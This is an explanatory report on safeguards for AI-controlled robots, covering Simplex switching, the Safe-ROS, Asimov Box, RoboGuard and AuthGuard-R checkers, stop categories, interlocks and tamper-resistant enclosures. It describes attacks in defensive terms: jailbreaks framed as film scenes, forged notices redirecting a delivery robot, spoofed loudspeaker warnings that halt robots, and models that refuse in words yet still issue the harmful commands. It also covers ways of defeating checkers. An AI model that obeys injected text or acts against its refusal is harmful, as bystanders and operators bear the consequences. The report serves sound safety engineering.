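If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the program checks ten times a second, the three terms are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.36 metres, so the program has to switch when the wall is 47 centimetres away. Braking immediately would take 25 centimetres, and the other 22 centimetres allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. With 100 checks a second, the switching distance falls to 27 centimetres.

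This condition doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a maker can install a new AI model without redoing the calculation, provided the robot's physical limits stay the same. But if a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 83 centimetres, and a program still set for a dry floor will switch too late.

The design also needs a safe fallback. Braking is usually enough for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that freezes mid-stride may fall on somebody. Its fallback controller has to keep it balanced, which makes the controller much harder to verify.

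### What the Safe-ROS team verified

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a version of this design built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot uses ROS (Robot Operating System), popular software for connecting a robot's programs. Its navigation software estimates the robot's position from a laser scanner and plans a route, but noise or a wrong position estimate can occasionally lead to an unsafe movement.

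A separate stop program reads the same scanner and applies one rule: stop the robot if an obstacle is within five centimetres. It sends its stop signal to an override program between the navigation software and the wheels. The override program normally forwards the navigation software's speed commands unchanged, but after a stop signal it sends a speed of zero instead.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the stop program by model checking, in which a tool explores every possible run of a program. They wrote the required property as:

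G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires the robot to stop eventually whenever it is too close to an obstacle. The tool could not express a time limit, so a program that waited a minute before stopping would satisfy the formula, even though the robot would have hit the obstacle long before then.

The formula also refers to what the program has recorded, not to the wheels' actual motion. The stop program records "stopped" immediately after it sends the stop command, without measuring whether the robot is still moving, so the property would hold even if the command never arrived.

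| Part of the robot | How the team checked it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop program | Model checking of its decisions | The robot stops too late |
| Override program | A mathematical proof about a model of its logic | The Python code that runs on the robot differs from the model |
| Laser scanner and the processing of its data | Simulation and laboratory tests | The scanner misses an obstacle |
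| Messages between programs, and the operating system | No formal verification | A stop signal arrives late or not at all |

In the tests, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In simulation, the navigation software drove too close to walls and objects so often that the team changed its settings, and the stop rule still took effect several times after that. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. These tests support the design, but they don't establish a safe speed. With brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared, a robot can stop within five centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 45 centimetres per second, even if the stop signal takes no time. The Simplex condition avoids this problem by requiring more distance at higher speeds.

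In the prototype, the navigation and safety programs ran on the same computer and used the same scanner, so a crash or a blocked scanner could disable both. The full design calls for separate processors and sensors.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could enforce the five-centimetre rule. Software is more useful when stopping is not the safest response. For example, a robot that stops beside a radiation source may need to drive back to the door, and a simple circuit cannot plan the route.

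### The Asimov Box

The Safe-ROS checker protects against mistakes by the robot's navigation software, while Princeton University's Asimov Box is meant to protect against a user who deliberately gives the robot harmful instructions. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes the box, which is based on equipment for inspecting nuclear weapons.

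Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a genuine warhead. A detailed radiation measurement could do this, but it could also reveal the warhead's design, which the country that owns it wants to keep secret. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, an instrument from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separates a "red side", which handles the sensitive measurements, from a "black side", which handles information that is safe to share. The host country and the inspectors each provide parts of the instrument, so neither has to rely entirely on the other's equipment.

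In the Asimov Box, the robot's language model is on the black side. It receives the user's request and sends a sequence of commands meant to fulfil it to the checker on the red side, over a one-way data link. Engineers can build such a link from an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The checker applies the rules and sends the commands, possibly amended, to the motors.

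With a one-way link, the language model cannot read the checker's rules or receive its reasons for rejecting a command. This makes it harder for a hostile user to refine a plan until it passes, but still possible, because the user can see whether the robot moves and the robot's cameras can give the language model the same information.

The checker also receives only the commands the AI produces, not the user's prompt, so a story in the prompt cannot mislead it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that present a harmful request as a scene in a film. The survey also describes models that refuse a request in words but still produce the commands to carry it out. Checking the commands catches these cases, which a check of the model's reply might miss.

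But the checker doesn't receive honest explanations either. If somebody asks the robot to break a window to free a person from a burning room, the checker receives only the commands to break the window. A hostile user might still get words to the checker, for instance if the commands include free text such as an object's name, or if the checker reads signs through a camera.

Glaser and colleagues do not explain how the checker would change a command. Reducing a speed is fairly simple, but removing a step can create a new danger. If the plan is to carry a cup to the table, lower it and open the gripper, a checker that removed only the lowering step would make the robot drop the cup.

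With the Asimov Box, the language model could still plan something harmful, but the checker is supposed to keep the commands from reaching the motors. Princeton's Keller Center, which supports the project, introduces it by asking whether robots could "forget" how to do harm, though the box would not remove anything from the model.

### Testing a cube before moving it

The Asimov Box uses a procedure called KnowDanger to decide what to do with each plan. Glaser and colleagues illustrate it with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and a request to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium, and the robot has access to a scale and a Geiger counter, which detects radiation. The procedure works as follows:

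1. The language model turns the request into a plan, which the checker receives before the robot acts.
2. The checker examines the plan. If it finds the plan safe and is certain, the robot carries it out. If it finds the plan unsafe, it silently drops the command.
3. If the checker is uncertain, it selects a physical test, such as weighing the cube, and commands the robot to perform it.
4. The result updates the checker's information about the surroundings, and the checker examines the plan again.
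5. If the checker cannot verify that the plan is safe, it drops the command.

A solid aluminium cube with five-centimetre sides weighs about 340 grams, while a uranium cube of the same size weighs about 2.4 kilograms. A scale can easily tell them apart, even if they look the same to a camera. The scale could not tell uranium from tungsten, which has almost the same density, but the Geiger counter could.

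KnowDanger chooses between tests by their value of information, which is the probability that a test would change the decision multiplied by how much the change would matter. Suppose the checker would otherwise approve the plan, there is a 20% chance that the cube is uranium, and loading uranium would do 1,000 units of harm. A test that always identified the metal would be worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units, so the robot should perform it if the time and trouble involved amount to less than 200 units. If the robot then weighs the cube, finds that it is 340 grams, and the chance of uranium falls to 1 in 100,000, a further test with the Geiger counter is worth 0.01 units, so the checker would probably skip it.

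To run these tests, the checker must be able to command the robot as well as filter commands from its AI. A test can also be dangerous, since the robot may have to pick up a hazardous object to weigh it. If the checker drops commands silently, a hostile user has less to learn from, but an honest user cannot tell whether the checker has refused the request or the robot has broken down.

Glaser and colleagues have not published measurements that would support the claim on Princeton SGS's *The Lab*, the project page of the university's nuclear security group, that the Asimov Box is "a robust defense" against misuse. Their demonstration illustrates the procedure, but they report no error rate, number of trials or test against people trying to defeat the checker.

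### When the checker counts as certain

A language model can be confident and wrong, so KnowDanger uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's probabilities into a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. KnowDanger takes this step from KnowNo, an earlier method in which a robot asks a person for help if too many answers remain in the set.

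To set up the method for the cubes, engineers could show the model 99 cubes whose metal they already know. For each cube, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct metal. If the model gave it a probability of 95%, the score is 0.05. The engineers then arrange the 99 scores from smallest to largest and choose a cutoff. For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position:

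k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.

Suppose that score is 0.7. When the robot meets a new cube, the set includes every metal with an error score of 0.7 or less, meaning every metal to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to aluminium, 40% to uranium and 5% to steel, the set contains aluminium and uranium, so the checker needs a test. If the model gives 96% to aluminium, the set contains only aluminium, and the checker treats the answer as certain.

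The 90% figure comes from ranking the error scores. If the new cube comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cubes, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the correct metal. This holds even for a poor model, which has a higher cutoff and therefore produces larger sets and more requests for help.

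A miss rate of one in ten is high for a safety rule. Engineers can reduce it to one in 1,000, but they then need at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no kth score to use as the cutoff. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If only two cubes in every 100 are uranium, a method that misses both and gets every aluminium cube right still has 98% coverage.

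A hostile user can defeat the guarantee by choosing which cubes the robot sees. Suppose the model's errors during calibration were mostly on painted cubes, which made up a tenth of the total. A user who presented only painted cubes could make the set exclude the correct metal nearly every time. The engineers' calculation would still be correct, but the new cubes would no longer resemble the ones they used for it.

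Physical tests make this harder, because paint changes how a cube looks but hardly changes its weight. However, the user might also prepare for the test by using a hollow cube of a heavy metal, which can weigh as much as a solid aluminium one. A checker that relied on the weight would then calculate that a second test would add little. An operator could therefore require both tests for any unfamiliar metal object, even when the calculation suggests that one is enough.

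KnowDanger also has a step called introspective planning, which can remove answers from the set. It uses a knowledge base to pick the reasonable interpretation when several are possible. This helps when an ordinary user gives a vague instruction, since most people who ask a robot to load a metal cube want to move something harmless. But a hostile user benefits from the same assumption, so the checker should not rely on it to skip a test when a mistake could be serious.

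### A small checker or a capable one

The stop program in Safe-ROS has one plan, which sends a stop command when an obstacle is too close. Engineers can examine every possible run of a program this simple, but it cannot recognise hazards such as boiling water or a uranium cube. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-enabled robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account.

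RoboGuard, a checker described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), combines a language model with temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The language model turns general safety rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings. A second stage checks the robot's plan against those rules and repairs it if necessary. In tests with attacks designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%.

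This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true number could be higher or lower. An operator could lock the robot after a few refusals, but a prankster could then put it out of service.

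The second stage's logic is reliable only if the first stage has described the situation correctly. If the language model doesn't detect a hand next to the mug, it may not write a rule that protects the hand, and the plan will pass. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that researchers tested models in everyday scenarios, such as helping someone in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers tested the models as robot controllers, not as checkers, but a model that approves a harmful command in one role may well do so in the other. Using the same model for both roles is especially risky, because a trick that works on the controller may also work on the checker.

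A robot can use both kinds of checker if the capable one can only add restrictions. A small checker might enforce a maximum speed, and a language model might reject movements that are within that limit but dangerous in context. If an attacker deceives the language model, the speed limit still applies. If the model could grant exceptions to the limit, deceiving it would remove both protections.

Using both checkers would block more harmless actions than using either alone. If the small checker wrongly blocks 1% of them and the capable one independently blocks 5%, together they block about 6%. Owners annoyed by this have a reason to look for a way to turn the checkers off.

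### Safe movements on an unauthorised mission

An action can satisfy every safety limit and still be unauthorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot delivering a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The robot can drive there slowly and without touching anyone, so a checker that looks only for physical danger would not stop it. But the medicine would end up in the wrong place, and anyone could have put up the notice.

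AuthGuard-R adds a second checker that verifies authorisation. Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. The language model can then propose any action, but the robot carries it out only if it is within the signed mission and a separate safety checker also approves it. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

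AuthGuard-R also records where each piece of information came from. The camera may report that a door is closed, for example, but text it reads, such as a notice, cannot change the robot's destination, so the checker does not have to determine whether the notice is genuine.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions that they had designed to be physically safe. The safety checker alone allowed all 11, as intended. With the authorisation checker added, the system rejected all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions. They then tried 240 times to redirect two language models with false information. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions.

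The results show the advantage of checking proposed actions against a fixed list, since the checker's decision does not depend on how easily somebody can mislead the language model. The tests used symbolic descriptions of actions, so they do not show how the system would perform on a moving robot. If the robot's position estimate were wrong, for instance, the checker could approve a delivery to Station 101 while the robot was at Station 103.

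The list can also be wrong. In an early test, the robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but that condition was missing from the mission, so the checker allowed an unnecessary return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the checker rejected the return.

AuthGuard-R and the Asimov Box protect against different people. AuthGuard-R trusts the operator who signs the mission, so it would treat a harmful mission as authorised if the operator had signed it. The Asimov Box treats the operator as a possible attacker, but its checker does not receive the operator's request, so it could not detect that Station 103 was the wrong destination. A robot could give the Asimov Box's checker the signed list of permitted places and objects without the operator's original words. The checker could then detect a changed destination without being exposed to a persuasive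 story.

All these designs depend on every motor command passing through the checker. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker cannot alter the checker or send commands to the robot after the check. They also warn against letting the robot carry out the language model's commands directly if the checker crashes. Their prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python, which a maker could run on a separate, protected computer.

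## Cutting power to the motors

A robot needs a power interlock, a circuit that lets energy reach the motors only while certain conditions hold, because a checker that blocks dangerous commands can't prevent every accident. A faulty drive can move an arm without any command, and a robot may already be moving fast when somebody steps in front of it.

### From the button to standstill

A robot arm's emergency stop button typically has two contacts, each in its own circuit, and the arm can move only while both circuits carry current. Pressing the button opens both contacts, stopping the arm. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so damaged wiring stops the robot instead of disabling the button without anyone noticing.

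The safety controller monitors both circuits, which engineers call channels. If only one opens, the controller still stops the robot. It also blocks a restart, because a mismatch between the channels is a sign of a stuck contact or a short circuit. Without this comparison, one contact could stick unnoticed and leave only the other to stop the robot.

The safety controller then acts on the motor drives, many of which have a function called safe torque off. This function removes the energy a motor needs to produce torque, commonly by blocking the signals that make the drive switch current through the motor's windings. Some robots use a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that physically disconnects the power supply. On Epson's robots, safe torque off opens a relay that cuts the motors' power, according to Epson's *Safety Functions*.

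Without motor torque, a raised arm would sink under its own weight, so robot joints often have spring-loaded brakes. Current holds the brakes open while the arm works, and the springs close them when the current stops. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions* describes a safety circuit with two switches, either of which cuts the power to both the motors and the brakes.

The sequence can start without anyone pressing a button if the robot exceeds a limit. If an Epson robot exceeds its maximum speed, for example, the controller triggers safe torque off immediately. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* warns against relying on the emergency stop to safeguard people, because somebody has to press it. If the worker takes a second to react, an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre before the stop begins. Universal Robots (2018) gave a stop time of about 400 milliseconds for two of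 its arms, and an arm braking steadily from the same speed would travel another 20 centimetres in that time.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in whether and when the power goes off.

| Stop category | What happens | What triggers it on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | A joint exceeds its factory torque limit |
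| 1 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Somebody presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | A light curtain or scanner detects somebody |

A category 0 stop works even if the drive has failed, but the arm may leave its planned path as it stops. A category 1 stop keeps the arm under control, but it relies on the drive for a fraction of a second longer. The safety controller can limit the risk of the drive failing during that time by monitoring the arm and cutting power at once if it does not slow as expected.

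Category 2 suits interruptions that happen many times a day, since the arm can resume quickly. But the motors still have power, so the safety controller has to keep checking that the arm is not moving. Emergency stops are not allowed to use this category.

### Watchdogs, resets and padlocks

A robot also needs to stop if its main controller crashes and sends nothing. A watchdog timer counts down from a set time, such as 100 milliseconds, and the main controller restarts the count by sending a regular signal. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the timer triggers a stop.

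Designers have to decide how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose a controller sends ten signals a second by radio and one in 1,000 gets lost. A watchdog that stopped the robot after one missing signal would do so about 864 times a day. If it waited for three in a row and the losses were independent, it would stop the robot by mistake about once every three years. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, so false stops would be more common than that. Waiting for three missing signals takes roughly 0.3 seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels 30 centimetres.

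A watchdog detects only a missing signal. An attacker who has taken over the main controller can keep sending the signal while driving the arm into a person, so the robot still needs its speed and force limits.

Restarting after an emergency stop should take two deliberate actions. Somebody releases the button, which must not by itself start any movement, then checks that nobody is near the arm and gives a separate restart command. The rules for a light curtain are looser. Universal Robots allows its arms to restart either automatically or after a manual reset when a protective device has stopped them. An automatic restart is reasonable if the curtain is so close to the arm that nobody can stand between them. If there is room, a person can walk through the beams and stand inside, where the curtain no longer detects them.

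None of these stops makes a robot safe to repair. Safe torque off can leave a dangerous voltage inside the drive, and a colleague could reset an emergency stop without knowing that somebody is working on the machine. Before technicians work on the motors or wiring, they therefore follow a procedure called lockout/tagout. They disconnect the energy supply, padlock the switch in the off position and attach a tag with their name. Each technician keeps the key to their own padlock. If the robot has a battery, they have to disconnect it as well as the mains.

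### What the reliability ratings mean

Robot makers often describe their safety circuits as "PL d, Category 3" or "SIL 2". Performance Level d is the second highest of five levels in the standard ISO 13849-1. Safety Integrity Level 2 comes from a separate family of standards. Both levels allow between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when needed. Category 3 describes a circuit layout in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. It is unrelated to the stop categories.

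Universal Robots quotes a rate below 1.8 dangerous failures per 10 million hours for each safety function. At exactly that rate, a given function would fail dangerously about once in 630 years on one arm running continuously, and about 1.6 times a year across 1,000 such arms. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury would also require someone to need the function before anyone noticed the fault.

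The rate covers only the robot's part of the stop. If a factory adds a light curtain with one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the engineer has to add the two rates, which gives 2.8 per 10 million hours.

Two channels help only to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed when somebody presses the button. If the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as water in the cabinet or the same software mistake in both. The joint figure becomes:

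0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The risk is now about 51 in a million, about 50 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. A third identical channel would hardly reduce it, since the water would reach that channel too. Halving the share of failures that are shared would almost halve the risk, so a designer can reduce it more by giving the two channels different parts, separate power supplies and software from different programmers.

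The calculation leaves out intruders, who can make both channels fail at once. The ratings depend on how often parts wear out and how well the circuit detects it, so a robot would get the same rating even if its safety controller accepted new programs from anyone on the network. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the safety controller on some of MiR's mobile robots kept a default password that anyone could find in manuals, so an intruder could load a program that disabled the emergency stop triggered by nearby obstacles. An intruder can also disable both channels just before sending a dangerous command, whereas random faults mostly happen when nobody is in danger.

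### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safer because the arm has somewhere to rest. A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres in the fall, the energy released is:

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules

The same robot walking at one metre per second has only 30 joules of kinetic energy. Cutting its power to prevent a collision at that speed could make it fall, which would release almost 18 times as much energy, and it might land on the person it was about to hit. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

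An early version of Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication with it failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still kept its robots behind barriers. The Digit 5, introduced in September 2026, is meant to work without them and can stop or sit down when people come near. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels.

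A humanoid needs working balance software to sit down. If that software has crashed, or an intruder controls it, the safety controller can only leave the power on or cut it and let the robot fall. A designer could give the software two seconds to lower the robot and then cut the power regardless. This limits the danger, but an intruder could still swing the arms during those two seconds. A humanoid's power cut is therefore less independent of its main software than an industrial arm's, unless the maker adds a separate balance controller that an intruder cannot reach.

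IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, pointed out that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. ISO 25785-1, now in preparation, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots that balance actively. ISO's summary of the committee draft defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so a maker cannot assume that cutting the power makes the robot safe. The draft is supposed to cover all significant hazards in workplaces closed to the public, but the summary does not give a required method of stopping or a time limit. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Agility proposed the standard and is helping to write it. The company has rare experience with such robots, but also an interest in rules that its own product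 can meet.

Work on the draft began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* reported on a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published when the reviewers wrote. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so makers may have to show that their humanoids are safe before there is a finished standard to follow.

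ISO 25785-1 will not apply to homes or to flying robots. A two-kilogram drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground at about 70 kilometres per hour with roughly 390 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. A controlled landing is usually safer, but it again requires working motors and software to control them.

Even an arm on a fixed base can drop what it is holding when power is cut. An emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm also cuts power to the tool connection, but a stop triggered by a light curtain does not. A magnetic gripper powered through that connection would drop a steel plate when somebody pressed the emergency stop button. Universal Robots tells installers to connect grippers so that a power interruption does not create a hazard. A gripper held shut by springs would keep hold of the plate, but it would also stay closed on a trapped finger.

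Brakes cause a similar problem. If a robot stops while lifting a patient out of bed, locked joints keep the patient from falling but leave them hanging in the air, so carers need a way to lower the arms by hand. An arm that has pinned somebody against a wall may have to move backwards before they can get free. Universal Robots' arms back off after exceeding the force limit, but the standard controller controls this movement, which is not part of the certified safety function. If the standard controller has failed, the arm could stop with the person still pinned.

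### Power that somebody has to renew

Every stop described so far needs a trigger, such as a button press or a broken limit. With a "live" signal, like the one considered for Deshapriya's chip, the motors would have power only while the signal kept arriving. The enabling switch on many industrial robots' handheld controllers already works this way. It has three positions, and in manual mode the arm moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle one. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

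A digitally signed signal could do the same job over a longer distance. Unlike a watchdog's signal, it would show that the robot still has permission to work. A stolen robot would stop even if nobody noticed the theft or a stop command couldn't reach it. But a robot with a valid signal could still injure someone if its AI model were faulty.

How quickly the robot stops depends on where the interlock is. Wilkins's wireless power supply would not stop a robot that already had a battery. The Digit 5 can work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, so if the authorisation controlled only the charger, a fully charged Digit 5 could keep working for that long after its owner withdrew permission. An interlock between the battery and the motors would act within a fraction of a second, though an owner could still bypass it.

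A lost connection would have the same effect as a withdrawn permission, and Digit's early falls show what can happen when a robot cuts power because it has lost its connection. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises defining in advance how a robot should leave each task when it loses authorisation, because stopping midway can create risks. A humanoid might sit down, for instance. The battery would have to power this movement after the permission had ended, and a hardware timer would then have to cut the power, or a hacked robot could keep moving indefinitely.

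Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such plans by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. This would catch cases that a planned demonstration misses, such as a signal that fails while one foot is in the air. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how fast the hardware interlock responds and how often the robot's fallback routine succeeds after a deliberately introduced fault. Both measurements would suit the same test.

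### False alarms that halt a robot

Making a robot easy to stop also makes it easy to disrupt. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on robots that take spoken instructions. An attacker can hide a cheap loudspeaker near the robot and play a short warning, such as "thermal runaway detected in motor", without breaking into any system. The robot's software transcribes the warning, and the language model that chooses the robot's actions reads it and stops the robot.

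Steinberg and Gal used a simulated household robot and four models that handle images and text. At each decision, a model received a picture of a room, the current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose one of 25 actions. The researchers inserted false warnings into the transcript and counted how often the model stopped the robot. The table gives the results for the six most effective phrases.

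| Model | One phrase | Same phrase three times | Three different phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |

Repeating a warning made little difference or reduced its effect, but combining different warnings stopped every model more often. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to the models treating different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. The warnings were not independent, because they all came from one loudspeaker, but the models could not detect this from the text. Warnings that a camera could check worked less well. Across all the tests with single phrases, the motor warning stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, while a report of a spill on the floor stopped it only 2.4% of the time.

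Telling the model to be suspicious of audio can reduce these stops, but it can also make the model ignore real dangers. Steinberg and Gal compared seven versions of the model's standing instructions, using the five most effective phrases. The models stopped in an average of 67.6% of trials when told to trust the audio, compared with 11.7% when told to treat all audio as unreliable. With the latter instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings.

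Some robots also lost time without stopping. Under the suspicious instructions, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it used its turn to acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task. It often paused in the same way without an attack, so the attack added about 31 percentage points to the total disruption.

Steinberg and Gal trace the weakness to the models' general tendency to follow instructions. In their tests, a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed stopped about as often as the original (14.5% of the time compared with 13.8%), so less safety training would not have solved the problem.

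The experiments used no physical robot and tested only changes to the instructions. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking speakers' voices before the text reaches the model, or leaving emergencies to hardware interlocks, but they tested neither. A light curtain would not react to a loudspeaker, and a wired emergency button must be pressed by hand. Those devices can also cause false stops, but an attacker has to be at the button or the beam, where people are more likely to notice.

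False stops waste time and can make staff less careful. If a loudspeaker halted a warehouse robot every ten minutes and each stop led to a five-minute inspection, the robot would lose half its working day, and staff would soon be tempted to restart it without looking. Steinberg and Gal warn that operators who receive many false alerts learn to ignore them. A robot that ignored speech would avoid these false stops, but it would also ignore a person shouting that their sleeve was caught.

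A maker could reduce the harm from false alarms by basing the type of stop on how reliable the warning is. An unverified shout could trigger a category 2 stop, which leaves a fixed arm powered and holding its load while somebody checks the area and lets it continue. Pressing the emergency button or exceeding a hard limit on speed or force would still cut the power. A humanoid would need a planned response even to a shout, such as standing still or sitting down, so that a stranger with a loudspeaker couldn't make it fall.

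## Shielded enclosures and tamper response

A safety controller can stop a robot only while connected to the motors, and anyone who can open the robot can disconnect the controller. Some designs therefore put the controller and its memory in a protective box. People often call such a box "shielded", a word that covers four kinds of protection.

### Four kinds of shielding

Electromagnetic shielding is a layer of metal that keeps electrical noise away from a circuit. Robots need it because their motors switch large currents close to sensors that produce tiny signals, and noise on a speed sensor's cable could look like movement. A thin metal shield does little to stop someone from drilling through it.

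The other three kinds are meant to protect against people. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, define tamper resistance as making entry slow and difficult, and tamper evidence as ensuring that a later inspection reveals the entry. A tamper response is an automatic reaction, such as erasing secret keys, triggered when sensors detect an intrusion.

| Kind of protection | Example | Effect on an owner with a drill |
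|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic shielding | A thin metal screen over the circuit | Almost none |
| Tamper resistance | A steel box, or hard resin poured over the circuit | Slows them down |
| Tamper evidence | A seal that tears | Leaves a mark for an inspector to find |
| Tamper response | A sensor that triggers the erasure of keys | Disables the device before they reach the circuit, if it works |

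Tamper evidence works only if somebody looks for it. A factory technician might check a seal every month, but few people would check one inside a household robot. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider using seals and cameras to protect AI chips in data centres. They note that intruders can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argue that it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips without being caught. This is less reassuring for robots, because a single altered robot can injure somebody.

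### How a mesh detects a drill

A common tamper sensor is a conductive mesh, a thin track that winds back and forth over every side of the box. If the gaps in the track are 0.2 millimetres wide, a 0.3-millimetre drill bit cannot pass through without damaging it. The mesh then triggers a response as follows:

1. A circuit inside the box repeatedly measures the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much electric charge it can hold).
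2. The drill damages the track, and the measurement moves outside its permitted range.
3. The circuit erases the secret keys, ideally within milliseconds, before the intruder can reach the memory that holds them.
4. Without the keys, the device can no longer sign messages or decrypt its data.

Erasing a bank's keys when someone tampers with the enclosure is enough to protect them, because the keys are what the thief wants. Someone who opens a robot to remove its speed limit may have no use for its keys. Erasing a robot's keys protects people only if the motor drives need signed permission from the enclosure to run. Otherwise, the intruder can keep rewiring the robot.

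The mesh also has to work while the robot is switched off, when an intruder could most easily open it. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the first meshes needed continuous battery power, which shortened the device's life. According to Staat and colleagues, the device has to treat even a brief power failure as tampering, because someone could have altered the monitoring circuit while the power was off.

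A newer method needs no battery because it derives the key from the mesh itself. Small manufacturing differences give each mesh its own pattern of capacitances, and the device calculates its key from this pattern when it starts. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. A hole in the mesh changes the pattern, so the device can no longer produce the right key. But the calculation may take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne consider too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so they suggest adding faster sensors.

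Staat and colleagues tested a third method, which fills a metal case with radio waves and watches for changes in how they reflect. A robotic rig pushed needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. It was less sensitive in a working server, where fans and changing temperatures disturbed the signal, but over ten days it reliably detected needles one millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres. For machines that need repairs, the method has an advantage over a mesh, which cannot be opened and resealed. A technician can open the case, close it and record a new reference signal.

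### What the top security level requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) introduces the standard's four security levels, which cover software and testing as well as physical protection. The table lists the main physical requirements, based on summaries from the security company atsec (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024).

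| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a tamper response at removable covers and doors, and protection against probing through openings. The device must also have built-in protection against abnormal conditions, such as extreme temperatures, or pass tests under them |
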